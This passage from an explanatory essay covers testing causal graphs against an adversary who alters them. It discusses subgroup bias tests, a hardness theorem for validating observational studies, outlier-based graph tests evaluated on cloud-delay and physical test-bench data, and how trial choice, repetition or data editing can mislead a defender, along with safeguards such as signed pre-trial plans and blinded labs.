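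This version compares average effects, so biases that cancel out can go undetected. *Detecting critical treatment effect bias in small subgroups* (De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach with a test that allows a chosen amount of bias and checks every subgroup for more. An adversary who knows the allowance can keep the bias just below it. A small trial also helps the adversary, as a small sample does in an ordinary independence test.

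### Why agreement proves less than disagreement

Without further assumptions, a defender cannot use a trial to establish that a graph's predictions are nearly right for every kind of patient before approving it. *The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data* (Fawkes, O'Riordan and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a test wrongly approves a biased study at most 5% of the time, whatever the form of the bias, it also approves an unbiased study at most 5% of the time.

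This is because a bias can be confined to a very small group. Suppose an observational study gives the right effect for everyone except one kind of patient, who makes up one in a million. A trial of 1,000 people has about a 0.1% chance of including such a patient, so its results will almost certainly look the same as if the study had no bias. A larger trial doesn't solve the problem, because the affected group could be smaller still. The theorem is similar to the hardness result for independence tests, and an assumption about smoothness again gets around it. Fawkes and colleagues assume that the bias changes gradually between similar patients, which lets them calculate ranges that contain the true effect with high probability, even for patients outside the trial.

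The problem is milder for a single average, because one patient in a million can hardly change the mean when outcomes are bounded. In the hormone example, where one slope describes everyone, a defender can use the trial to show that the gap between the predicted and the randomised slope is smaller than 0.1. If the true gap is 0, an 80% chance of showing this requires about 1,710 patients, 27 times as many as it takes to detect the gap of 0.5.

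### Accidents that act as experiments

An accident can sometimes serve as an experiment. If a pharmacy dispenses far too high a dose, or a failing disk slows a database, the defender can see which other variables respond. Orchard and colleagues turned this idea into tests of a causal graph in July 2026. The tests can work with a single abnormal record, provided there are enough normal records to show what is usual.

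They rely on the principle that weak outliers rarely cause strong ones. Suppose a shop's web page has a delay so long that only 1 in 200 normal records is as extreme, while the database behind it has a delay of 1 in 10,000. Could the page have slowed the database? Among 10,000 normal records, about 50 have page delays at least this extreme, but only one has such a database delay. So at most one in 50 of those page delays, or 2%, can come with a database delay this extreme. (This argument is about averages. For an individual delay the rule holds only approximately, and with high probability.)

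The rule does not apply to the root cause, the variable whose normal behaviour broke down, since that can take an extreme value for reasons outside the graph. Suppose the defender knows that the database failed. The test then leaves the database out and examines only the page:

- Under the true graph, database → page, the page is less unusual than its cause, so there is nothing to explain.
- Under the reversed graph, the page has no cause. A 1 in 200 delay appeared in a component that was supposedly working normally, which gives a p-value of 0.5%.

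If the defender knows only that at most one component failed, the test leaves out each variable in turn and keeps the largest p-value. For the reversed graph, leaving out the database gives a p-value of 0.5% and leaving out the page gives 2%. The larger is 2%, so the test still rejects the graph at the 5% level. The true graph passes because leaving out the database removes the only surprising value. If the defender allows for two failures, nothing is left to test in this example.

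In a larger graph, the tests combine the surprises from all the variables except the root cause. Orchard and colleagues propose adding them up, taking the largest, counting those above a threshold, or comparing their whole distribution with the one expected under the graph. Taking the largest works well for detecting a single edit by an adversary, provided the outlier is strong. With 19 variables, this test rejects the graph at the 5% level if any one of them has a value at least as improbable as 1 in 371. Adding up the surprises works better when there are many errors and the outlier is moderate.

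The more powerful versions of the tests estimate how each variable normally depends on its direct causes. Simpler versions of the first three tests, like the calculation for the page and the database, need only each variable's own history. Their guarantee against false alarms holds only if the true graph has at most one path between any two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows.

All the versions also assume that nobody selected the record for being extreme, which may be the hardest condition to meet in practice. A defender who runs the test because the web page was slow has already selected an unusual page delay. An engineer's report of a broken disk would be a safer reason to run the test. Guessing the root cause from the same record also invalidates the guarantee, so the test for an unknown cause tries every possibility.

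An outlier can reveal mistakes only among the variables it affects. The tests can detect a graph that gives an affected variable no causes, only unaffected causes, or causes that are really its effects. Even then, the outlier's effect may weaken as it spreads to other variables. In the first drug example, a dispensing error that produces a 1 in 10,000 dose puts X about 3.9 standard deviations from its mean. With a correlation of 0.45, the hormone moves by only about 1.7 standard deviations on average. If the defender knows about the error, one such event reveals the reversed arrow M → X about 40% of the time. Further errors of this kind would make detection more likely, because the tests can combine several events.

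### Cloud services and a physical test bench

Orchard and colleagues first simulated graphs of 20 variables, each with 1,000 normal records and one outlier. Their tests rejected a graph less often when more of it was correct, and lost only a little power when the root cause was unknown.

They then used PetShop, a dataset of delays in a cloud application, recorded before and after 18 abnormal events. As Eulig and colleagues did with their cloud data, they reversed the arrows in the call diagram and used the result as the causal graph. In the permutation test, this graph did better than random in every traffic scenario. The outlier tests rejected it more often than their false-alarm rate allows, and under high traffic they rejected it for almost every event. These results are compatible because the permutation test is much easier to pass.

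Light measurements from the Causal Chambers, a physical test bench whose causal graph should be accurate, provide a comparison. Across 58 experimental settings, the simpler versions of the tests rejected this graph no more often than the chosen false-alarm rate. The versions that model each variable's causes rejected it slightly more often, perhaps because of errors in estimating those models.

The test bench makes the cloud result more credible, because the same simple tests did not raise too many alarms on a graph that is probably right, but it doesn't rule out other explanations. The true cloud graph may have several paths between two services, which would undermine the simple tests' guarantee. Services that share a machine may also have a hidden common cause, in which case the call diagram is incomplete but nobody has reversed an arrow. A defender looking for tampering should also run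 the tests on the approved graph, to see whether the same event contradicts both graphs.

### When nobody can run the experiment

Fawkes and colleagues note that trials large enough to measure an effect are often too expensive, slow or unethical. No ethics committee would approve randomly assigning people to smoke for thirty years. Other interventions, such as removing an organ, cannot be undone, so a mistake in the experiment is as harmful as the mistake it was meant to prevent.

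A milder intervention may be acceptable, but the trial needs more people. Halving the spread of doses quadruples the number of patients needed. Researchers could also randomise an offer of help to quit smoking instead of smoking itself. If the offer changes the behaviour of one person in five, the difference between the groups shrinks to a fifth, so the trial needs 25 times as many people.

When a trial is possible, it may make the graph unnecessary for the decision at hand. A hospital that has measured the drug's effect on blood pressure directly can act on that measurement. It still needs the graph for questions the trial did not cover, and the trial may provide no check on the graph's answers to them.

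### Arrows that the experiment does not test

The disguised reversal from the recheck section shows how misleading a successful trial can be. There the adversary turned the first drug's graph, X → M → Y ← Z, into one with five arrows:

X → M, X → Y, Z → M, Z → Y, Y → M

Suppose the defender fits both graphs' coefficients to the records, then runs a trial that randomises the dose. Both graphs predict that one extra unit of the drug raises the hormone by 0.5 and blood pressure by 0.25. The trial will confirm both predictions, however many patients it includes. Yet the altered graph implies that changing the hormone has no effect on blood pressure.

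A trial that randomised the hormone in about 40 patients, for instance with a second medicine, would expose the reversal, because blood pressure would rise by 0.5 per unit of hormone instead of staying the same as the altered graph predicts. An adversary who controls the choice of experiment will therefore propose the dose trial, which the altered graph will pass, making it look well tested.

Choosing arrows to test at random prevents this kind of steering but covers little. If the defender can test only three of 30 arrows, a random choice will miss a single altered arrow 90% of the time. It is better to start with the arrows that the next decision depends on, especially those whose direction came from an expert rather than the data.

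### Tampering with the experiment

An adversary who cannot choose the experiment may still be able to weaken it. In the example with the missing common cause, cutting the trial from 63 patients to 20 reduces the chance of detecting the gap from 80% to about 35%. The adversary can also repeat the trial and report only the most convenient result. Each trial of 63 patients misses the gap 20% of the time, so ten trials have an 89% chance of producing at least one that appears to support the altered graph.

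An attacker can also target the lottery itself. If a clerk can see the next dose and gives the higher ones to sicker patients, the hidden common cause affects the dose again. If the doses follow X = U + noise as before, the trial will show a slope of +0.2, as the altered graph predicts. The attack is even easier for someone who can edit the results, because adding 0.5 to the recorded hormone level for every unit of dose also changes the slope from −0.3 to +0.2.

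The defender can make tampering harder by signing a plan before the trial begins that lists the number of patients, the comparison to be made and the doses assigned by lottery. A laboratory that does not know the doses should measure the hormone and sign each result. After the trial, the defender can compare the doses with facts recorded before the lottery, such as age or earlier test results. A strong relation suggests that someone interfered with the assignment, although this check can miss a cause that nobody measured.

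None of these precautions helps if one adversary controls the plan, the lottery and the laboratory, so the defender then needs a second trial at a site the adversary cannot reach. In the hormone example, another 63 patients would give an 80% chance of detecting that the graph is false.
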